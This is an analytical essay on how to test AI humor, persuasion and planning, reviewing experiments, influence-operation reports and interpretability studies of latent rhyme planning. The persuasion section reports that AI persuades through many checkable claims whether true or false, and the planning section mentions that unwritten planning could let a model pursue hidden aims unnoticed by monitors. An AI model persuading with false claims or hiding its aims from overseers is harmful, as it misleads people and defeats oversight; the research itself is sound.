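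In the fall of 2026, an AI "comedian" called Tiffany Sloane gained 360,000 Instagram followers in three weeks, according to an investor quoted in *AI Comedians Are Stealing Jokes on Instagram to Sell OnlyFans Subscriptions* (Torpey, 2026). But The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* reported that the character was performing human comedians' jokes and had copied the movements and outfit color of one of them, George Brett Olson. The account also advertised adult content, so some followers may not have come for the comedy. A forecasting question that used followers as a proxy for humor would have counted the account as a success.

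### How the design changes the verdict

A rater who sees one joke can't notice that a system always tells the same one. At the frequencies Jentzsch and Kersting reported, if ten people had each asked ChatGPT for a joke, the chance that at least two would have heard the same one is above 95%. Each of them might still have given it a good rating. Gorenz and Schwarz avoided this problem by asking for 20 different answers to each prompt, but their raters saw only three at a time. A whole comedy set is a harder test because it also needs variety, an order that builds, and callbacks to earlier jokes.

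The result of a humor test depends as much on the human opponents as on the AI. Gorenz and Schwarz's amateurs earned $2.58 for nine jokes, and beating them doesn't show that a model is as funny as a professional comedian. The winning oogiri answers set a much higher standard. On one of the two websites, the researchers used only prompts with at least 100 answers, so the "human" score there comes from the best of at least 100 attempts, while each model made one. A fairer comparison would let the model write 100 answers too. If a person then chooses the best one, that person deserves part of the credit. If the model chooses, its score also depends on how well it recognizes a good joke.

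People can rate the same joke differently depending on who they think told it. Gorenz and Schwarz mention an experiment in which people found written jokes funnier when they believed that the comedian Chris Rock had told them. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, participants rated jokes supposedly by an AI called JOSH, although people on Reddit had written most of them. To measure prejudice against AI, researchers need a second group that rates the same jokes with a human name or no name attached.

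Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the jokes is right for testing a claim about joke writing, but less obviously right for a claim about performing, because comedians use who they are as material. Huang and colleagues' act works only if the audience knows the performer is a machine. In other live shows, the AI's contribution is hard to isolate. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes a 2023 show in Los Angeles in which two teams of comedians competed, one of them with AI tools. A win for the team with AI tools could be due to the software or to better performers.

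Using AI judges can reverse the result. In the oogiri study, human raters put all three models below the average human answer, while GPT-4.1 put all three, including itself, above the *best* human answers. The AI judges' ratings of funniness correlated only .17 to .27 with people's. When an answer had nothing to do with the prompt, people found it unfunny, but Gemini rated it as highly as an average human answer to the right prompt (last row of the table). This may be because the AI judges' funniness ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, and irrelevant answers are unexpected.

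*HumorRank* (2026) uses AI judges to rank nine models. The rankings by two judges had a Kendall correlation of .889, which means that they agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of models. This shows that the ranking is reliable, but the judges may agree only because they share a taste for novelty, which would be a method effect. More reassuringly, in a separate check on hard pairs of jokes, people agreed with the AI judges about as much as they agreed with each other. A developer can reasonably use such a leaderboard to compare two versions of a model, but not to establish that either is funny.

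Finally, old jokes can make a model look better or worse at humor than it is. Raters may laugh at a famous joke that the model copied from its training data, but those who already know the joke will be bored by it. Any study of joke writing needs to check for copying by both people and models. Gorenz and Schwarz excluded 18 people who admitted copying their jokes, and searched the internet for ChatGPT's headlines without finding any of them.

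### Whether humor is too subjective to measure

A skeptic could object that testing for humor is pointless because funniness is a matter of taste, and raters do disagree a great deal. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them. If that means all three chose the same joke, it is barely more than the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The paper also reports moderate agreement on a statistic that counts the AI judge as another rater, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. The AI judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs, but with only 60 pairs, this could be luck.

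Averaging over many people removes much of the disagreement. If the ratings of two random people correlate at *r*, the average of *n* people's ratings has a reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is only .10, the average of four raters has a reliability of .31, which is poor. But the contests with crowd ratings in Hessel and colleagues' data have about 73 ratings per caption, and an average of that many has a reliability of .89. A second crowd of the same kind would rank the captions in much the same order, even though any two of its members would often disagree.

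Taste in humor is at least partly shared, because people can predict what a crowd will like. Hessel and colleagues' human participants picked the crowd's favorite 84% of the time. The oogiri raters, only four per answer, also reproduced the order of the votes other people had cast on the websites. Agreement was probably lower in *HumorGen* partly because its raters chose between jokes of more similar quality. Similarly, rankings of the five best models agree less than rankings of all models.

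The same arithmetic shows that the raters' disagreement alone doesn't explain the AI judges' low correlations. Even if two oogiri raters' scores correlated at only .05, the scores of a judge who knew the average taste perfectly would correlate at about .42 with the average of four raters. The AI judges reached .27 at most.

Adding raters makes an average more reliable but doesn't show whose sense of humor it represents. If half an audience rates a joke 6 and the other half rates it 0, while everyone rates a second joke 3, both jokes average 3, and adding more raters like these wouldn't separate them. Yet a comedian could build a career on jokes like the first by finding the right audience, but not on jokes like the second. This kind of disagreement is a validity problem because "funny" means something different to each audience.

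The caption contest has at least two audiences. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, an expert matched and ranked the finalists perfectly, but predicted which of two captions the crowd preferred only 60% of the time on one set of pairs and 40% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper suggests that experts value originality while crowds want something accessible. This result comes from one expert, and Mankoff and the other experts in the earlier study agreed strongly with each other. Even so, anyone claiming that AI is funny has to specify whether it must amuse the editor, the crowd or somebody else.

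### What would show that AI is funny

A system would give good evidence that it can *recognize* jokes if it predicted which of two new jokes a specified audience will prefer as accurately as a typical member of that audience does. The jokes should be newer than the system's training data and come from several formats. Models are close to this standard for cartoon captions. Given the oogiri results, the test should also include surprising answers that make no sense.

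To pass a test of explaining jokes, a system should write explanations of new jokes that readers like at least as much as those by several human writers, not just one researcher, when the readers don't know the source of each explanation. The system should also identify a joke as having no point when it has been altered to spoil the humor.

The claim about *writing* humor must state whom AI is being compared with. The 2024 ratings already support "AI writes short jokes that Americans find funnier than an ordinary person's". Testing "as funny as a professional" requires professionals and AI to answer the same new prompts, with the same number of attempts and the same person choosing the best. It also requires enough raters to rule out a difference that matters, and a search for copied jokes. An absolute standard is also important because every average in Gorenz and Schwarz's studies was below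 3, the midpoint of the scale, so ChatGPT could outdo the amateurs without being very funny.

Testing for *being funny with an audience over time* would take something like a ten-week run at a comedy club. Each week, the same performer would deliver a new AI-written set and a new human-written set in random order, to an audience that included many returning members and didn't know which was which. Nobody would edit the AI's material. The researchers would record laughter and ask people which set they would pay to hear more of. The last few weeks would be the most informative, because returning members would by then have heard any jokes the AI tends to repeat.

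## Testing for persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than humor. A researcher can ask people what they think, have a random half of them talk to an AI system that argues for one side, and then ask everyone again. Any difference between the two halves beyond chance comes from the conversation. It is uncertain whether the result extends from paid volunteers in an experiment to voters who never asked to be persuaded, a step that Kane calls extrapolation.

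### Four outcomes called persuasion

"AI is persuasive" can mean that AI *changes a stated attitude*, so that someone rates a tax proposal 60 out of 100 instead of 50, or that it *changes behavior*, for example by getting that person to sign a petition. It can also mean that AI *makes a change last* until the next election, or that it *influences a population* and not just the people who talked to it.

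To move a population, a persuasive message isn't enough. The system that delivers it also needs access to people and their attention. Roughly,

population shift = share of people who take part × average shift among them × share of the shift that lasts

If a system moves everyone who talks to it by 10 points, but only one voter in a hundred talks to it, the electorate moves by 0.1 points, and by less once the effect fades. Most experiments measure only the effect on people who talk to the system.

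### Contests between AI and people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans each spent about ten minutes debating another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than against a human who did not have them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). The more quotable figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is the same result expressed as a percentage (1.812/2.812), excluding ties.

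In every other condition, participants tended to finish more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. GPT-4 was therefore competing with people who mostly failed to persuade their opponents, in a format with short, timed stages and randomly assigned sides. The original paper also concluded that GPT-4 did better with personal information than without it. *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error, as the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .07).

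*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers to check whether persuasion made people more or less accurate. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The baseline for both figures is about 50%, because the persuader argued for the right answer about half the time, so someone who ignored the persuader would still choose the answer they argued for on about half the questions.

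Accuracy is easier to interpret. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, so Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much. But its lead over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. After quiz takers had confidently rejected a wrong answer that Claude argued for, they followed its advice less often, whereas the same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Testing only a single conversation may therefore overstate how well a deceptive system could persuade the same person over time.

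In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform the human persuaders overall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found an average difference between AI and people of only 0.02 standard deviations, which was also not significant. But results varied considerably with the setting, and the studies used older models.

The strongest evidence comes from a series of four experiments with 6,923 participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set leading models against much better human persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were free to research them for weeks, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each type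 of persuader moved British participants' views on a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The models used, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may do even better.

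### Skill or speed

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

Speed is an advantage in a text chat, so a test of whether AI shifts opinion more than people do there should include it. But speed is construct-irrelevant variance in a test of whether AI *argues* better than champion debaters, and the AI only tied with them when it was slowed down. The platform also prevented people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign office with prepared answers might do better than the debaters did.

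An earlier and much larger study had already pointed to the volume of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They estimated how much each of several changes added to a model's effect:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
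| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The small gain from tailoring fits the corrected result from the debate study. The top row matters most to a forecaster because two versions of one model differed by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A forecast based only on the growth of computing power could therefore miss most of the change, in either direction.

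Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points, whether or not the claims were true. When told to rely on facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants in those experiments were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of the claims were false.

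This mechanism makes extrapolation harder, because it works only on people who keep reading. In a typical conversation in the 2026 experiments, the AI sent the participant roughly 1,800 words over six exchanges in 14 minutes. Paid participants put up with that, but someone who gets an unexpected political message probably won't.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, so AI can change at least some behavior.

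The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The two effects correlated at .05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and at .18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points. The strategy with the largest effect on signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model mix approaches such as arousing emotion and helping people plan when and how to act.

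The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only 15 data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .05 runs from about −.47 to .55, which includes moderate correlations. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The difference in who was affected is more informative. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Campaigners already distinguish changing minds from mobilizing supporters, and forecasters should ask about them separately.

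AI also raised more money than human canvassers in the last of the 2026 contests with human persuaders. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Here the model gave facts about what a donation achieves, so information can also affect behavior if it is about the action itself. Giving away part of a small bonus is still a much smaller step than changing one's vote or handing over a month's salary.

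### How long the change lasts

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an influential experiment in which people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Many readers took this as evidence that the effects of AI persuasion last.

Political attitudes seem to revert faster. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants in the contests with debaters and canvassers were surveyed again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers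 had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Conspiracy theories may differ from policy views because a fact that refutes a theory continues to refute it, whereas people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration from all sides. If so, results for one kind of belief are not a reliable guide to the other. The time of measurement also matters, since the claim "AI can shift political opinions by more than 10 points" was true on the day of the conversation but false by the follow-up survey.

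The surviving 1.9 points are still important evidence of validity. Just after a chat, a participant might give the answer the researchers seem to want, but is unlikely to do so months later, so at least part of the original effect was real.

### What AI laboratories measure

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and AI companies want results before they release a model. OpenAI used to test models such as o1 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The models wrote replies to existing posts, and raters judged how persuasive the replies were compared with those by Reddit users. OpenAI's models scored around the 80th to 90th percentile.

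This test compares the apparent quality of single messages, not conversations. The raters did not have to change their own minds, and a reader can admire an argument but still reject its conclusion. The human replies came from forum users, so a high percentile doesn't show that a model is as persuasive as an expert.

Other tests replace the human target with a second model. OpenAI had one model play a con artist and try to get money from another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which a model tries to change the vote of a voter simulated by OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly all the models tested succeeded more than half the time. Using the same simulated voter makes it easy to compare models, but the success rate depends on how readily o4-mini changes its vote. Human voters might also get bored and leave the conversation, which the simulated voter never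 does.

In that test, models with greater general capability were more persuasive. The 2025 experiments with people found no reliable advantage for larger models among those that companies had already trained for public use. These results don't directly contradict each other, because size and capability are different. But before using simulated voters to rank models, a developer should check that tests with real people produce a similar ranking, just as AI judges of humor need checking against human audiences.

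In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing for and guarding against dangerous AI abilities. The framework covers severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and said it would rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse. OpenAI had not found that its models were unpersuasive. Any forecasting question that depended on OpenAI's persuasion rating would have lost its source.

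### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's investigations of misuse are one of the few sources of evidence on AI persuasion outside experiments. OpenAI published its first report on influence campaigns in May 2024, and Michigan Public (2024) noted that the operators had used AI to write comments and invent people but had drawn little engagement from real audiences. Some of the few real users who responded called the posts fake.

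OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two more ambitious campaigns. Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Its local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for and seem to have written much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

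The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles under the names of invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that real media outlets published nearly 100 of these articles. The campaign's AI-written social media comments appeared to draw little attention. OpenAI found that, across the campaigns, efforts to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

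These cases are a skewed sample, since OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches. The operators' own reports are also poor evidence of success, because operators have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors. Most importantly, OpenAI reports how many people a campaign reached but doesn't measure anyone's opinion before and after.

### Weak persuasion or weak distribution

The experiments may overstate how persuasive AI is, which would explain the gap between their results and those in the field. Their participants agreed to take part, were paid and gave the AI their full attention. Much of the effect faded within months, and quiz takers learned to distrust an AI that misled them. Alternatively, AI may be about as persuasive as the experiments suggest, but campaigns can't get enough people to listen.

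The failure of the AI-written comments fits the second explanation better. In the 2025 experiments, even a 200-word message with no conversation moved readers by about 7 points, so AI text can persuade people who read it. The comments apparently had few readers. The Iranian operators also worked to get articles into real publications, which makes sense if their main problem was finding an audience. Still, a comment from an unknown account differs from a message in a survey, so we can't infer from the failure how well a long conversation would work outside a survey.

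In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 12.9 points and 1% of voters talk to it, while an advertisement moves people by only one point but reaches half of voters. The chatbot shifts average opinion by 0.13 points and the advertisement by 0.5. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise its effect to only 0.26 points, but if 4% of voters talked to it instead, its effect would be 0.52 points, slightly more than the advertisement's.

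Campaigns can buy some of this attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. It also concluded that traditional campaigns were much easier to scale. A chatbot could therefore be cheaper for a small campaign but still unable to swing a national election.

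Reaching people is much harder for an outside campaign than for a company that already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer that tilted its chatbot's answers would already have listeners, and it could repeat its arguments before their effect faded. Nobody has shown whether repetition would sustain the effect or lead users to discount the arguments, as happened in the quiz experiment. A forecast about "AI persuasion" should therefore state who controls the system and how it reaches people.

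Distribution better explains what has happened in the field so far, but both explanations could be true, and a field experiment could measure them separately. Suppose a campaign sends 200,000 voters an ordinary, unpaid invitation to chat, and 1% accept. That percentage measures distribution. The system then talks to a random half of these 2,000 people about the campaign's issue and to the rest about something neutral, and all 2,000 receive a survey about their views some weeks later. If everyone answers and opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is about 2.6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish an effect of 13 points from one of 5, but not to detect the 2 points that might remain by the following year.

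## Testing for planning

Someone who says that an AI system can plan may mean that it produces plans that work, or that it considers future steps before it acts. An AI system, like a person, can do one without the other. A chess player who follows a memorized opening has a good plan without thinking ahead, and a beginner may think ahead carefully and still lose.

Planning as a *result* means finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one. Testers can check for it by carrying out the plan and seeing whether it reaches the goal, without knowing where the plan came from. Planning as a *process* means reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). A system can reach a correct answer without this process, or use it and still get a wrong answer, so researchers need evidence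 that the system represented a later step and that this representation changed what it did earlier.

A company that wants a delivery schedule needs only the result. Hanna and Ameisen care about the process because a model that plans without writing anything down could pursue a hidden aim without alerting the people who monitor it. Forecasters may also care, since a system that looks ahead is more likely to cope with problems that have no published method. On Borsboom's causal account, a puzzle score measures looking ahead only if the score rises because the model looks ahead.

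### Blocksworld

Researchers who build planning software have long used a puzzle called Blocksworld. A single hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can't move a block that has another on top. Suppose the yellow block is on the red block, and the blue block is on the table beside them. The goal is a stack with red on top, blue in the middle and yellow at the bottom. This plan works:

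1. Unstack yellow from red.
2. Put yellow down on the table.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on yellow.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

Once yellow is out of the way, the hand should move blue onto yellow before putting red on blue. Putting red on blue first would meet part of the goal, but the hand would then have to take red off again before it could move blue.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and a similar puzzle about delivering packages. A program checks whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal. Disguised versions of the puzzles replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings. With random strings, "unstack yellow from red" might become "xq7 k9 p3". Ordinary planning software treats the original and disguised versions as the same problem, but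 a language model can no longer use what it has read about blocks and stacking. The disguised versions are therefore an altered-item test of whether a model works from the stated rules.

In a later update of the paper, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 undisguised Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, and an older OpenAI model did so for 6.8%. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sequence of actions and asked for the resulting arrangement, it was right only 31.8% of the time. This is some evidence about how GPT-4 produces plans, as well as how often they work, because a system can't plan by imagining its actions if it can't predict their results.

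Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that language models were "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. One of them, Subbarao Kambhampati, gave a reason to expect this result. A language model takes the same amount of time for each *token* (a word or part of a word) however hard the problem is, so he thought it couldn't be reasoning in a principled way on its own. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) discuss his argument in *What's the plan?*

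This was a fair description of GPT-4, but the argument about time applies mainly to models that have to answer immediately. Since late 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and these models can use more computation on harder problems by writing more.

### Planning scores since GPT-4

The best evidence on what changed is Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they have since updated with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight puzzles from a 2023 competition for planning software. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans took more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and a program checked every plan.

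| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning software, a 2023 winner) | 234 | 234 |

If planning means producing plans that work, the claim that language models can't plan is now false. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer among the best models, solved more standard planning tasks than a competition winner.

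Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of puzzles. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the other seven puzzles combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 211 tasks and Gemini solved 201. Scorpion Maidu also ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed far more computing power.

The newer models depend much less on familiar words. On the disguised tasks, where meaningless names replaced familiar ones, GPT-4.1 solved none, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer than before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight puzzles from their structure alone, so it may have remembered how to solve them. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because it lost no more tasks on the four puzzles it didn't recognize (from 141 to 134) than on the four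 it did (from 104 to 97).

These scores are weaker evidence of how Gemini arrived at its plans. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table, then built the required stacks from the bottom up, a well-known recipe that always works and never requires looking far ahead. A correct plan for hundreds of blocks is therefore better evidence that the model can carry out many steps accurately than that it can think ahead. Finding the *shortest* plan is much harder, because the recipe moves some blocks unnecessarily. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional planning software still has a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest.

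### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a few months before those results, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on hard puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

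Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks, but the models' accuracy fell to around zero soon after eight. Accuracy collapsed similarly on the other puzzles, though at different sizes. As the models approached collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

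The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argues that the models ran out of tokens. Claude Opus wrote most of it. At about 10 tokens a move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. This is a valid objection to scoring the larger puzzles, and the revised Apple paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. But the token limit doesn't explain the collapse, because a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to cut their answers short. However, the models also made illegal or wrong moves early on, and with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

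Longer answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves without an error 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Its accuracy on whole puzzles can therefore collapse even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. This explains part of the result but probably not all of it. A first error around move 40 implies an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move, and at that rate Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle less than half the time.

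Lawsen's most damaging point is about River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and the original paper had counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases. Their main finding on this puzzle still holds, because models mostly failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

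Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and they are right that this tests knowledge of a familiar method. But their own Tower of Hanoi test is no better a test of planning, because a simple rule determines every move. When they put the method in the instructions, the models still failed at about the same number of disks, so the obstacle was apparently carrying out a long procedure, not working out what to do. That failure counts against planning only if the construct includes carrying out a plan.

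The River Crossing puzzle is the best evidence in "The Illusion of Thinking" that models were poor at planning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few solutions to larger versions of River Crossing because they are rare on the web. If so, the model depended heavily on familiar examples in 2025.

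Later results contradict the suggestion of a fundamental barrier. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models could write valid plans of several hundred steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for an elevator puzzle. The puzzles differ from the earlier ones, but failures in long procedures were clearly not a permanent limit of language models.

### Looking for plans inside a model

Researchers can test for the process more directly by changing a model's internal activity while it writes, as Anthropic did in 2025 with rhyming poetry. A model that writes one word at a time could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line, or choose it first and write toward it.

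The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

That alone could be a coincidence, so the researchers intervened. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The full line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also affected the words leading up to it. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, the line ended with "jaguar". In 25 other poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

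This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme. But Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the most precise test, which showed that the intervention worked only at the line break, used only one poem. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

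Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download, with mixed results that depend largely on what they count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word, and the same representation must cause it to write words that prepare for that later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so the second condition is not met.

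A simple example that meets both conditions is "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". Among the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made it less likely to write "an". In rhyming couplets, changing the rhyme features made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme did not lead up to it any better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time.

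Maar and colleagues are more confident, calling implicit planning universal after testing 23 models, some with as few as a billion parameters. In one test, they removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance, which they take as evidence that it had planned the line around that rhyme. But a model that improvised might also pass, because at the end of the line it would choose a rhyme that fitted the words it had already written, and those words would later make the same rhyme easier to guess. Their interventions are better evidence of planning, because changing the model's activity before the second line also changed words in the middle of it.

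Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why interventions matter. In the largest models from three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases, though with only five pairs of poems the true figure could be from 48% to 78%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, so they weren't using the rhyme information present at the line break. Both models relied throughout on the last word of the *first* line, which is compatible with looking back for a rhyme when one was due.

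Jacopin also found no plan at the line break in four small models. Replacing all the activity there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin doesn't regard this as a refutation, because the models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and the tools for finding features were much coarser.

At least two models choose a rhyme before they write the line, and many others seem to do so weakly or not at all. These results don't show that a model can look ahead over hundreds of actions. A rhyme is usually fewer than ten words away, and Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning mechanism.

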